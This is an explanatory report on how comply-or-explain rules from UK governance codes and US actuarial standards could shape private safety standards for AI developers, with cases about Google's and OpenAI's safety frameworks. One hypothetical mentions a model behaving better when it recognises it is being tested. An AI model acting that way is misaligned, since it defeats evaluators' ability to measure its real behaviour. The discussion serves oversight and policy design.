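# Comply-or-explain rules in private safety standards for AI developers

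## What a comply-or-explain rule is

A comply-or-explain rule lets the organizations it covers depart from a recommendation if they disclose and justify the departure. Companies listed in the United Kingdom have reported under such a rule since the early 1990s, and most of the world's larger economies outside the United States have since adopted some version of it for company boards. A private body that writes safety standards for AI developers cannot pass laws, but it could write a standard that requires each developer to follow its recommendations or publish its reasons for departing from them.

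### Standards, developers and safety frameworks

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law-review article that favours governing AI through private standards, distinguishes technical standards from management standards. Technical standards specify things like interfaces, data formats and test procedures, while management standards set out how an organisation should oversee its work and handle its risks. A safety standard for AI developers would contain some of each, such as how to test a model and who inside the company has to approve its release.

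A standard-setting body is an organisation that writes and revises standards for others to follow. Some are consortia of companies, while others include academics, engineers and civil-society groups. A private standard is one that a non-governmental body issues under its own authority. Adoption is voluntary and, according to Mueller and Yoo, driven mainly by market forces. Governments can give a standard statutory force by writing it into legislation, so that a public authority or a court can penalise a breach.

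A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier systems as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones, so which systems qualify changes as the technology advances. Frontier developers have begun to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Each company writes its own framework and can amend it, whereas a recommendation from an outside body would let readers judge all developers by the same standard.

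### The Cadbury Report

Comply-or-explain rules go back to a British committee on company boards, which the Financial Reporting Council, the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up in May 1991 under Sir Adrian Cadbury. Cambridge Judge Business School traces the decision to a loss of investor confidence after the wallpaper group Coloroll and the Polly Peck consortium suddenly collapsed, even though their published accounts had looked healthy. The committee issued a draft in May 1992, received more than 200 written responses and reported that December.

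The Cadbury Committee's *Report of the Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance* (1992) centred on a Code of Best Practice, nineteen short provisions on boards, directors' pay and financial reporting. The Committee could not impose the Code, but the Stock Exchange intended to make a statement about it a continuing obligation of listing, and each company would have to "identify and give reasons for any areas of non-compliance". This policy became known as "comply or explain". Ira Millstein, an American lawyer who later worked with Cadbury on international governance principles, wrote in the Financial Reporting Council's anniversary essay collection, *Comply or Explain* (2012), that to his knowledge the policy first appeared in the Cadbury Report. Later British committees made the wording stricter. According to the governance magazine Board Agenda, the Greenbury Report of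 1995 required companies to "explain and justify" their non-compliance, where Cadbury had asked for reasons.

The Committee preferred this arrangement to a statute because it thought a statute would set a minimum and tempt boards to follow its letter rather than its spirit. The Stock Exchange granted listings as "competent authority" under the Financial Services Act 1986, so its power to list was statutory, although the Code was not. The Committee also warned companies that legislation would probably follow if they did not back its recommendations. An AI standards body that copied the Code without a counterpart to the Exchange would lack the part of the mechanism that had legal backing.

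### The four steps

A comply-or-explain rule begins with a recommendation. The Cadbury Code, for example, recommended that every board set up an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors (directors with no management job in the company). In AI, a standard-setting body might recommend that developers give outside testers four weeks with a new model before release.

The organization that receives the recommendation then chooses whether to follow it. A company with only two non-executive directors can recruit a third or keep two without asking anyone's permission. The Cadbury Committee expected that some smaller listed companies would be unable to comply with parts of the Code for a time and told them that they could give their reasons instead. The AI developer can likewise depart from the recommendation and give its testers two weeks.

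The addressee must then publish an explanation of each material departure, stating what it departed from, why, with what effect, and what it did instead. A departure is a failure to follow a recommendation, and it is material if it is large enough to affect the judgement of someone relying on the disclosure. The Cadbury Committee set no such threshold for its Code and asked for reasons for any non-compliance, although its outline for directors' statements on accounting standards did refer to "material departures". The disclosure also has named readers, who in the Cadbury system were the shareholders, and the statement went into the annual report. Boards had to address each area of non-compliance individually but did not have to comment on the provisions they followed. The Committee wanted auditors to review the statement before publication, but only for the eleven provisions on which they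 could verify compliance objectively, and to comment only if they found a departure that the company had not properly disclosed.

Finally, someone responds to the company's statement. Shareholders elect the directors and can question them at the annual meeting, and the Cadbury Committee looked above all to the large institutional investors to use that influence. It called the compliance statement "a ready-made agenda for their representations to boards". The Exchange's job was to enforce the obligation to make the statement, if necessary by publishing a formal censure. Shareholders were not always enthusiastic about their role. Cambridge Judge Business School's *1995 to present day* records that the drafters of the 2008 edition of the British code still wrote that shareholders could do more to show companies that they gave engagement enough resources and scrutiny.

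A comply-or-explain rule requires its addressees to disclose whether they followed the recommended conduct and to justify any departure, but it does not require them to follow the recommendation. Lexis Web's *Codes of Practice*, a legal reference page, explains that neither statute nor the listing rules required companies to comply with the Combined Code (which merged the Cadbury and Greenbury codes), only to state whether they had complied and, if not, why. A company with a two-member audit committee therefore breaks no rule if it reports the fact and gives its reasons, but it breaks the listing rule if it keeps quiet, however well the committee does its work. In the AI example, a developer that cuts testing to two weeks and publishes an honest account of why is within the rule, even if readers object that the decision is reckless. Whether a thin or evasive reason is enough depends on the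 standard the rule sets for explanations.

### How it differs from other kinds of rule

Under a mandatory requirement, a developer cannot publish an explanation instead of complying. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate those risks, and report serious incidents to the EU AI Office. A provider that skipped the evaluation would still be in breach even if it published a good reason for skipping it.

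Non-binding guidance is at the other extreme, because a developer can ignore it without having to explain why. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, publishes guidance of this kind in its technical reports on safety practice. Roberts and Ziosi observe in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that such documents often function much like formal standards.

A bare disclosure duty requires those subject to it to report facts but not to defend them. The 2023 United States executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has since replaced, imposed reporting requirements on developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence. A developer could meet that kind of requirement without comparing its conduct with a recommended practice. The German governance codes are closer to comply-or-explain. According to Board Agenda, they require companies to disclose non-compliance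 but not to explain it.

Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer decides for itself whether to comply and is judged afterwards. This differs from an exemption granted in advance, which someone else must approve. For example, in October 2025 the British government proposed AI "sandboxes", in which regulators would temporarily relax certain rules so that companies could test new products in real conditions. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes the proposal as one of several signs of a turn towards promoting growth.

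A comply-or-explain rule is most likely to be confused with a presumption of conformity, because the standard is voluntary in both cases. A presumption of conformity is a legal rule that treats anyone who follows a named standard as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing standards that will have this effect under the AI Act. A company that doesn't follow those standards doesn't have to explain why publicly, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements some other way. A comply-or-explain rule in a private standard has no such legal requirement behind it, and a developer that departs from the standard fully satisfies the rule by explaining why.

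### Why it might suit AI safety, and the first doubt

Much of the case for comply-or-explain rules rests on how quickly AI is changing. Schuett and colleagues point out that specific rules give developers certainty and are easier to enforce, but go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They also assume that many safety practices are still in their infancy and that developers are best placed to improve them. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that the traditional international standards bodies struggle with the speed and complexity of the technology, and should confine themselves to well-established problems and leave the leading edge to more agile partners. Under a comply-or-explain standard, a developer that departs from an outdated recommendation need only publish an explanation, whereas an outdated mandatory rule would force it to either run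 a pointless test or break the rule. If several developers give the same reason for the same departure, the standards body also learns which recommendation to revise.

Experts also often disagree about the best method. Roberts and Ziosi examined fairness in large language models and found no universal formula for it. Legal systems define discrimination differently, and some remedies reduce a model's accuracy. Whoever writes a mandatory rule has to pick a side in such a dispute. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer can use a rival method and defend it in public, and others can compare the results.

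Developers also release models in different ways, so one release procedure is unlikely to suit them all. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it after discovering a fault, but a company that has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Yoo expects AI standards to vary between industries because many systems are produced jointly by data suppliers, model developers and the firms that adapt and deploy the models.

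This argument supports flexibility but does not establish that flexibility should be voluntary. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers' incentives are not aligned with the public interest. They therefore want the law to mandate high-level principles, leaving developers to choose how to carry them out under close oversight by regulators and third parties.

The obvious doubt about comply-or-explain is that a developer can explain its way out of anything. Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance writing in the Financial Reporting Council collection, noted that a company that follows none of a code can report this in one sentence, just as a fully compliant company can. But he also wrote that by 2012 every EU member state and more than 60 other countries had copied or adapted the Cadbury Code, and that companies in continental Europe were appointing independent directors even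 where family owners disliked the idea. He attributed this to peer pressure and the threat of regulation, and added that having to explain non-compliance is embarrassing. The Dutch code of 2003 and the South African code of 2009 replaced "comply" with "apply" so that companies could deviate without shame, though he thought the effect of this change was debatable.

Company boards generally did not use explanations to avoid complying, but they had to explain themselves to shareholders who could vote them out, and legislators might have stepped in. By contrast, most of the people a dangerous AI model might harm have no vote in the company that built it.

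### Two senses in which the rule may "work"

Saying that a comply-or-explain rule works can mean that companies disclose their departures from its recommendations, or that their conduct becomes safer. The Cadbury Committee hoped for both, with the listing requirement letting shareholders know where their companies stood in relation to the Code, and shareholder pressure then speeding up the spread of best practice. Disclosure is much easier to check, since anyone can compare a company's published statement with the list of recommendations.

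A comply-or-explain rule can get developers to disclose their departures without making models safer, and it can also change a developer's conduct when there is nothing to disclose. Suppose a standard recommends giving outside testers four weeks. If every frontier developer reports that it gives them two and cites its competitors' release dates as the reason, disclosure is complete and no model is safer, although governments and customers have learned that the whole industry departs from the recommendation. If a developer instead grants the full four weeks to avoid explaining itself in public, the rule has changed its conduct even though it has no departure to disclose.

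There is some evidence that British companies changed their conduct under the Code. Baroness Hogg, then chairman of the Financial Reporting Council, wrote in 2012 that combining the posts of chairman and chief executive had been common in 1992 and had become highly unusual. The Council maintains the Code, so she was not a disinterested judge, and some of the change had begun before the Code existed. The Cadbury Committee said the Code closely reflected existing best practice, and around two-thirds of the 250 largest listed companies already had audit committees when it reported.

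Hogg's example also concerns whether a recommended practice was adopted, not whether it achieved its intended result. The Committee believed that a code like its own would have brought several recent company failures and frauds to attention earlier, but it could not test that belief. The link between adoption and results is even less certain for AI because the recommended practices are so new. Even if every developer followed every recommendation on testing, one could still release a model with a dangerous capability that the tests failed to detect.

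## What counts as a material departure

In the United States, a private body called the Actuarial Standards Board writes standards for actuaries, who estimate the cost of uncertain future events for insurers and pension plans. An actuary who departs materially from a standard must disclose and explain the departure. The Board has defined the terms of this rule much more precisely than the Cadbury Committee defined its own, so a body that writes standards for AI developers could borrow much of the wording. The accountability would be harder to copy, because actuarial standards bind individual professionals who answer to a disciplinary board outside their employer, and AI developers have no equivalent.

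### "Must", "should" and "may"

The Board's standards are called Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs). ASOP No. 1, which the Board adopted in March 2013, defines a deviation as "the act of departing from the guidance of an ASOP". Its definitions apply to every other ASOP that does not define the same term differently. *Temporary Prohibition on Use of Credit History on some Personal Lines* (Watkins, 2021), a letter to Washington State's insurance regulator, reproduces the text.

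"Must" means that the Board does not expect the actuary to have any reasonable alternative. "Should" marks the normally appropriate practice, although an actuary may conclude that it is unsuitable or impractical for a particular assignment. "May" marks a practice that would be reasonable in many circumstances, often given as an example. An actuary deviates by failing to follow a "must" or a "should", but not by passing over a "may".

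Some actuaries objected to this treatment of "should" after the Board circulated a draft in December 2011. The Board received thirteen comment letters. Some commenters argued that nobody had previously thought a missed "should" needed disclosure, so the Board was in effect changing its existing standards retroactively. Others asked how "must" and "should" still differed if departing from either led to disclosure. A committee of the Board reviewed the existing standards, decided that the definition did not change their meaning, and kept it. In practice, the two words now differ mainly in how often the Board expects an actuary to have a good reason for departing.

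The New Zealand Society of Actuaries draws a sharper line in its *Professional Standard No. 90*, a customised version of the International Actuarial Association's general standard, ISAP 1. In the revision that the Society prepared for 2025, members can depart from a "should" if they state the nature, rationale and effect of the departure. They can depart from a "must" only where it conflicts with the law, the Society's code of conduct or another applicable professional standard, and they still have to make the same statement. This split would probably suit AI better than the American version, because a standards body might accept reasons for shortening a test but none for giving testers false information about the model. The provisions it wrote with "must" would then be ordinary mandatory requirements, outside the comply-or-explain rule.

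Drafters who use the phrase "should consider" in a recommendation can end up requiring less than they intend. Under ASOP No. 1, an actuary who considers a step and rejects it as inappropriate has followed the guidance and has nothing to disclose. If an AI standard said that developers "should consider" giving outside testers four weeks with a model, a developer could discuss the idea briefly, give testers no time with the model, and truthfully report full compliance.

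### The materiality test

An actuary does not have to disclose every deviation. Under ASOP No. 1, actuaries need not apply the guidance to immaterial items, and an item is material if "its omission or misstatement could influence a decision of an intended user". An intended user is anyone the actuary identifies as able to rely on the findings. A departure is therefore material if learning of it could change an intended user's decision.

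The New Zealand threshold is higher than the American one. An omission is material there if the actuary expects it to significantly affect the user's decision-making or reasonable expectations. Suppose an actuary thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a client would change a decision if told about a shortcut. The actuary should disclose the shortcut under the American wording, because it could influence the client, but probably need not under the New Zealand wording. The lower American threshold seems preferable for AI safety, because the developer does not know the readers and a wrong decision could cause severe harm.

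Under both standards, the person who departed from the guidance also judges whether the departure was material. One commentator on the draft of ASOP No. 1 wanted actuaries to disclose enough for others to assess any decision to omit something as immaterial, but the Board disagreed and made no change. Leaving this judgment to the actuary may be tolerable when the reader is a client who can ask about it, but a member of the public reading a developer's safety report cannot know what the developer considered too minor to mention. An AI standard could avoid much of this problem by always requiring a few facts, such as how many days the testers had and which version they tested. Materiality would then determine only whether the developer also had to give its reasons.

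Whether a departure is material also depends on who the intended users are. An actuary can usually list them, and has no duty under the Board's standard on communications to address anyone else. A developer's disclosure would go to everybody. If the developer could name its customers as the intended users, it might reasonably conclude that a company buying a coding assistant does not care whether testers finished checking the model for help with biological weapons, even though governments and the public would care a great deal. The standard itself would therefore have to specify the intended users and include people who never bought the product.

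### How an actuary can deviate and still comply

Section 4.4 of the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), which covers actuarial communications, contains the comply-or-explain rule. An actuary who, in his or her own professional judgment, has deviated materially from an actuarial standard of practice (ASOP) "can still comply with that ASOP" by including an appropriate statement about the nature, rationale and effect of the deviation.

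The same language was added to the other ASOPs in May 2011, according to an article by the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, the profession's disciplinary body. The article says actuaries must also be ready to defend a deviation and should gather and keep the supporting material. For an AI developer, this might mean keeping the testers' schedule and the emails in which managers set the release date.

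Developers' lawyers would worry that a published departure could serve as evidence of negligence. Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 1 addresses the same worry for actuaries by stating that a deviation should not by itself be presumed to be malpractice. A private body can state what it intends by its standards, but it cannot bind a court. An appendix to ASOP No. 41 also warns actuaries that litigants may be able to obtain their recorded communications.

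The 2010 text has applied to actuarial communications since 1 May 2011, and the Board has been trying to replace it since 2022. The second draft, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Proposed Revision of Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 41*, removed the words "in the actuary's professional judgment" from the deviation clause. This would make it harder for an actuary to answer a complaint by saying that the deviation had not seemed material at the time. The change might matter less than it appears, because under ASOP No. 1 actuaries would still be expected to use professional judgment to evaluate materiality. A third draft followed in March 2026, and the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026) invited comments until 1 June. In June the Actuarial Standards Board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still listed the revision as unadopted,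 so the 2010 wording remained in force.

### The actuary who signs

A code of conduct shared by five American actuarial organisations requires their members to satisfy the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs) that apply to their work. This duty falls on the individual actuary. Under ASOP No. 41, actuaries should identify the person responsible for each communication. They may also name their firm, but this does not change their own responsibilities.

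Anyone who thinks an actuary has broken the code can complain to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline. Under its rules, *The Rules of Procedure*, the board can also open an investigation itself when information suggests a violation. Its chairperson and vice-chairpersons dismiss some complaints at the outset, with or without guidance to the actuary. If a case goes to an investigation and a hearing, the board then dismisses it, counsels the actuary or recommends a penalty, which only the organisations the actuary belongs to can impose. For example, under a policy on the website of PSCA, a retirement-plan association, the head of one pension actuaries' body must carry out penalties of up to two years' suspension once the profession's Joint Discipline Council has decided on them.

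The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline has a small caseload. It received 14 new complaints in 2023 (*Annual Summary of Activities 2023*, 2024), six in 2024 (*Annual Summary of Activities 2024*, 2025) and 19 in 2025 (*Annual Summary of Activities 2025*, 2026). It closed nine cases in 2025, dismissing six, counselling one actuary and recommending discipline in two. Since 1992 it has completed 716 cases that began with a complaint or adverse information, dismissing 553 and recommending discipline in 61, or about one in twelve.

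Only three of the 24 cases in progress during 2025 included an allegation that the actuary's work failed to satisfy an ASOP, while 22 included an allegation of harm to the profession's reputation. It's unclear why. Actuaries may be following the standards or disclosing their deviations, or clients and colleagues may rarely notice undisclosed deviations.

The board does much more work as an adviser. In 2025 it answered 114 confidential requests for guidance, 44 of them about the part of the code that requires actuaries to satisfy the standards. Some requests came from actuaries whose managers were pressing them to sign defective rate filings (documents that set out an insurer's prices for a regulator). Other actuaries asked about their duty to report a colleague, since the code also makes it an offence to ignore another actuary's unresolved material violation. An actuary under pressure can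 therefore check with the board that signing would put their credential at risk, and then tell the manager so.

Insurance law gives the actuary further protection. American insurers file statements of actuarial opinion with their regulators, and the trade-site article *A Guide to Actuarial Reports* classes these statements as regulatory documents. In 2025, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline took questions about who may serve as an insurer's appointed actuary and who is qualified to sign the opinions associated with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the organisation of state regulators.

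In Ireland, insurers and reinsurers must appoint a Head of Actuarial Function. Mondaq's *Central Bank Consults On Revised Domestic Actuarial Regime For Irish (Re)Insurers* reports that in July 2026 the Central Bank proposed to keep this requirement but to stop requiring the person to belong to a recognised actuarial association. If the proposal goes through, Irish law will still guarantee that the post exists, but its holder may no longer answer to a professional body. An AI standards body without statutory force would start with neither a legally required post nor a professional body to which its holder answers. An AI developer that disliked the opinion of the person meant to sign its report could publish the report unsigned, whereas an insurer that dislikes its actuary's opinion has to find another actuary.

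### Who could sign at an AI company

The chief executive is an obvious candidate because he or she can delay a release, but also has the strongest reasons not to and may know little about how the testing went. A head of safety or of model evaluation would know, but might not control the timetable. An outside tester would be more independent, but could vouch only for what the developer allowed it to see.

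A named head of evaluation seems the best of these, supplemented by two provisions from actuarial standards. When a team does the work, the New Zealand Society of Actuaries wants either the team leader or whoever signs off the product to identify who is responsible for meeting each requirement and to check that they accept that responsibility. When someone else has chosen an assumption that the actuary considers unreasonable, ASOP No. 41 tells the actuary to disclose who chose it, why, and that it conflicts significantly with the actuary's own judgment.

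A head of evaluation could use the same formula for a release date. They might write in the signed statement that the chief executive allowed five days for outside testing and that they thought this was too short. Readers would then know who made the decision and that the company's own expert disagreed.

As a signatory, the head of evaluation would still be in a weaker position than an actuary. No professional body could suspend them for signing a false statement or give them confidential advice beforehand. If they refused to sign, they would be relying on their employer's goodwill.

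### An example with 20 working days

Suppose an AI standard recommends that outside testers have 20 working days with the final model before release. The testers plan to spend 12 days running tests, five investigating odd results, and three writing their report and hearing the developer's reply.

A developer that gives testers 18 days instead of the recommended 20 has departed from the recommendation. Whether the departure is material depends on what the testers lost. If they completed the tests and the investigation in 17 days and wrote the report in one, their findings would be the same and a reader would have little reason to decide anything differently. But if they had to stop investigating signs that the model behaved better when it recognised a test, the missing two days could change a reader's view of the whole report. The testers are better placed than the developer to know which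 happened, so the developer should ask them before calling the departure immaterial.

With five days, the testers would complete less than half of the planned tests and have no time to investigate anything. A government official who read that outside testers had found no dangerous capabilities would surely want to know this. The departure is material under both the American and the New Zealand wording, even if the developer had an excellent reason, such as an urgent need to replace a faulty model already in use. The developer must still explain the departure and should include that reason in the explanation.

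A developer might instead give the testers the full 20 days but with an earlier version of the model. It would then follow the recommendation on time but depart from it on testing the final model. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which covers the statistical and financial models that actuaries use, suggests a way to judge how much the departure matters. One of the tests it lists is reconciling a model's output with that of earlier runs, given what has changed in between.

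The AI developer could check whether a change made after testing is material by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version. If the earlier version completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks and the final version completes 13, the testers' report is probably still a fair guide. If the final version completes 22, the report describes a much weaker model than the one on sale, and the departure is material. A developer that repeats none of the tests has no basis for claiming that the change was immaterial and should have to explain itself.

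Small departures can also be material in combination. ASOP No. 1 applies the materiality test to "a combination of related items" as well as to single ones. A developer might give testers 18 days with a two-week-old version of the model and leave out one of the software tools that customers will be able to connect to it. Each shortfall might look trivial, but together they could mean that nobody outside the company had tested the product as customers would use it.

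The standard would need to define some terms in advance, because a developer that wanted to avoid an explanation would look for a reading under which it had not departed from the standard. "Release" could mean the first paying customer getting access or the general launch, and "final model" could mean the trained weights alone or the weights together with the settings and safeguards around them.

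### Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google faced a similar question about model versions in February 2026, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher draws on monitoring by the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and alleged violations of them. She writes as a critic who wants stricter outside standards, but she includes the companies' replies.

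Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February Google released an upgraded version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that that model's existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the decision to launch. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card (a document describing a model and its testing). Gallagher infers from this that the upgraded Deep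 Think had been running on the new model all along, which would mean the public had used an unannounced model for seven days. Google's replies, as she reports them, do not confirm this.

The score alone is fairly strong evidence that the increase, of more than 50 percentage points, was material. A reader relying on the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro could well have viewed those evaluations differently after learning of the increase. But Deep Think is designed to reason at greater length, so part of the gap may reflect extra computing time spent on each problem. ARC-AGI-2 also consists of abstract puzzles, which provide little direct evidence of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Still, Google's wording as quoted refers to performance in general, and a company that doubts whether a large gain affects severe risks can test for those risks.

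Google says it ran more tests. If so, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, and the remaining dispute is whether it should have published the results. Under the AI standard imagined here, Google would have had to state at launch, without the Midas Project having to ask twice, which version its evaluations covered, how that version differed from the released one, and why it considered the earlier results sufficient.

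### OpenAI and the word "ambiguous"

The dispute at OpenAI was over what its framework required. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI says it is "activating associated safeguards", but on page 29 it acknowledges that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

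OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside commentators on AI safety, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the framework and concluded that it was not ambiguous.

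ASOP No. 1 directs actuaries who are unsure what a term means to ask the disciplinary board for guidance, and it warns them against strained interpretations. OpenAI, by contrast, was interpreting a text that it had written and that applied to no other company, and it did so when a product was ready to ship. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle a dispute over interpretation before release.

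Page 29 at least resembles a disclosed deviation, because OpenAI admitted there that its measures might appear to fall short. But the company presented its position as an interpretation of the rule under which it had not departed from anything. A standards body could prevent this by requiring developers to report any departure a reasonable reader could find, even if they interpret the rule differently. It would also have to decide what happens when a safeguard depends on a capability that nobody can yet measure well. If the standard treats such a capability as absent until someone proves otherwise, a developer with poor tests will have fewer departures to report than one with good tests.

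## What counts as an adequate explanation

An actuary's explanation usually goes to a client, so outsiders rarely see it. Listed companies publish their explanations in their annual reports, and researchers have been counting and grading these explanations for more than twenty years. Most companies follow most recommendations, but many of those that depart from one explain the departure badly or not at all. AI developers would probably do no better if they could choose what to say, so an AI standard would have to specify what an explanation must contain.

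### The British code and the listing rules

The UK Corporate Governance Code, which descends from the Cadbury Code, contains broad principles and more specific provisions. For example, one principle covers the board's engagement with shareholders, and under one provision a chair should not stay in post for more than nine years. The duty to report against the Code comes from the UK Listing Rules, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) makes and enforces.

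A company must apply every principle and explain how it has done so. Only the provisions are comply-or-explain under rule 6.6.6(6), according to *FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. An AI standard could have the same two layers. A principle might require that outsiders have a real chance to find severe risks before release, and a provision might say that they should have 20 working days to do so. A developer could give them only five if it explained why, but it would still have to show how it had met the principle.

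The listing rule requires reasons but doesn't define what makes them adequate. The Hampel Report of 1998 called for explanations to reflect a company's "special circumstances", according to Board Agenda. The European Commission's *Recommendation of 9 April 2014 on the quality of corporate governance reporting* (2014), which does not bind companies, has a section on explanations. The Accountant reported that the Commission wanted companies to state which parts of a code they had departed from, how and why they had done so, and how they had made the decision.

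The latest advice from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (March 2026), lists five criteria for an explanation. It should describe the background, give a convincing rationale for the alternative, cover the risks and how the company is reducing them, state whether and when the company intends to comply, and be understandable and persuasive. Companies can decide how far to address each criterion.

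### Counting and grading explanations

The most detailed British study, *Corporate Governance in the UK* (Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno, 2005), covers 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market. It examined 1,286 company-years of annual reports from the end of 1998 to mid-2004 and checked each against eight provisions of the Combined Code. Companies complied in 8,712 of the 10,288 cases, or 84.7%, and the rate rose from 76.7% at the start of the period to 91.4% at the end.

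The researchers then sorted the companies' responses to each departure into three groups: no explanation, a general explanation, and a specific explanation containing facts about the company that a reader could verify. BBA's 1998 explanation, for instance, counted as specific. The company said it had not yet appointed a senior independent director because three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters' 1999 statement that such an appointment was "unnecessary at present" counted as general.

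For a typical provision, about 90 of every 100 companies complied. Of the other ten, two gave no explanation, six gave an unconvincing one and two gave a genuine one. The number of genuine explanations may be too high, because the researchers did not ask whether a specific reason made business sense.

A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found most explanations unsatisfactory and their monitoring weak in many member states. In *What constitutes an explanation under Comply or Explain* (2012), the British regulator, the FRC, acknowledged these doubts and, after looking informally at some 60 British annual reports, conceded that the criticism sometimes applied in Britain too.

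The FRC now reviews a sample of companies each year. According to its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number disclosing at least one departure fell from 73 in 2022 to 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. It then rose to 39 out of 100, according to the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026). The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and the board's annual review of its own performance. Nearly all the companies named the provision they had departed from, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026), but the FRC still found the quality of explanations inconsistent.

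Macfarlanes also reports that the FRC considered 39% broadly consistent with a long-term pattern of around one third. The last five figures average about 46%, so the pattern is not very steady. The companies change from year to year, and chance alone could move the result of a random sample of 100 by several points. But chance could not plausibly account for the fall from 63% to 28%, which the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributed mainly to increased compliance. The 2026 figure is the first under a revised edition of the Code.

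### Stock phrases

Rentokil Initial told its shareholders in 1998 that giving directors contracts longer than 12 months was in "the best interests of the company". The FRC's 2026 guidance quotes a company that justified keeping a non-independent chair by saying its non-executive directors had determined that he or she "continues to lead the Board effectively". Almost any company could write either sentence in any year, and a shareholder would learn nothing from it about whether the departure from the code was sensible.

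Companies gave better explanations for departing from a provision when their reasons varied. Some companies without a senior independent director feared that appointing one would divide the board, while others pointed to the strong non-executives they already had. More than 40% of departures from the senior independent director provision came with a specific explanation, compared with 14% of departures from the nomination committee provision. An AI standards body would also need specific reasons to decide which recommendations to revise.

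In its 2025 review, the FRC paraphrased the explanation of a company that had reviewed its board with an internal questionnaire instead of hiring an outsider. The company said the questionnaire was anonymous and therefore encouraged honest answers. The FRC wanted to know when an outsider had last reviewed the board, why none had done so that year, what the internal review had found and whether an external one was planned. Its example of a more robust explanation described a board whose external review had been due in 2021. The nomination committee had postponed the review every year because directors kept changing, and had used an internal evaluation with a third-party survey instead. This explanation is more informative, but the board still had not committed to an external review four years later. An AI developer could explain in equal detail why every release was too urgent for full testing.

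Investors gave companies little incentive to write better explanations. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that most companies repeated the same explanation year after year until they switched to full compliance. In *“Comply or Explain”*, MacNeil and Li (2006) studied FTSE 100 companies with an established record of non-compliance. They found an apparent link between a company's share price and investors' tolerance of its departures from the Code. They suggested that investors relied on the price to avoid the harder work of comparing the company's arrangements with the Code's.

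The supermarket chain Morrison departed from six of the eight provisions in the 2005 study and had no non-executive directors and no audit committee. Its annual report said that the directors were "mindful" of the Code and regularly reviewed the situation. Shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. They pressed for change only after Morrison had taken over its rival Safeway in 2004 and issued four profit warnings. The company appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. If readers of an AI developer's explanations also waited for a sign of trouble before objecting, that sign might be the accident that the testing was meant to prevent.

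Investors may also have missed useful information. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues compared companies that complied or gave specific explanations with those that gave general explanations or none. The first group's shares returned an average of 5% a year more, and the gap exceeded 12% after they adjusted for company size and the ratio of book value to market value. They did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, though they thought it was likely to matter. The gap suggests that a poor explanation can be a sign of a poorly governed company, but it doesn't show that better explanations improved performance.

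### Silence about departures

Companies in the 2005 study gave no explanation for 17% of their departures, even though the rule required one. The share was above 25% for the provisions on the number of non-executive directors, their independence and the membership of the remuneration committee. FM magazine's *UK FRC* quotes the regulator's 2023 review, which still found unexplained departures. In these cases, companies gave only the date by which they expected to comply, which shows how long a departure will last but doesn't explain why it was necessary.

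Other companies claim to have complied when they have not. In one of its annual reviews, the FRC found that unexpectedly many companies claimed full compliance but could not demonstrate it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC report on improving comply or explain reporting* (2021). In its 2026 guidance, the FRC again described several companies that had reported full compliance without disclosing a clear departure. It also criticised statements that a company had complied "other than where expressly stated below", because readers then often have to search the report for the exceptions.

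This makes the annual totals hard to interpret, since they include only the departures that companies disclose. Some of the Code's provisions also let a company count as compliant after following only part of what they recommend. For example, an audit committee can leave out any points it considers irrelevant in the FRC's minimum standard on external audits, as long as the annual report makes clear which points the committee followed and which it did not.

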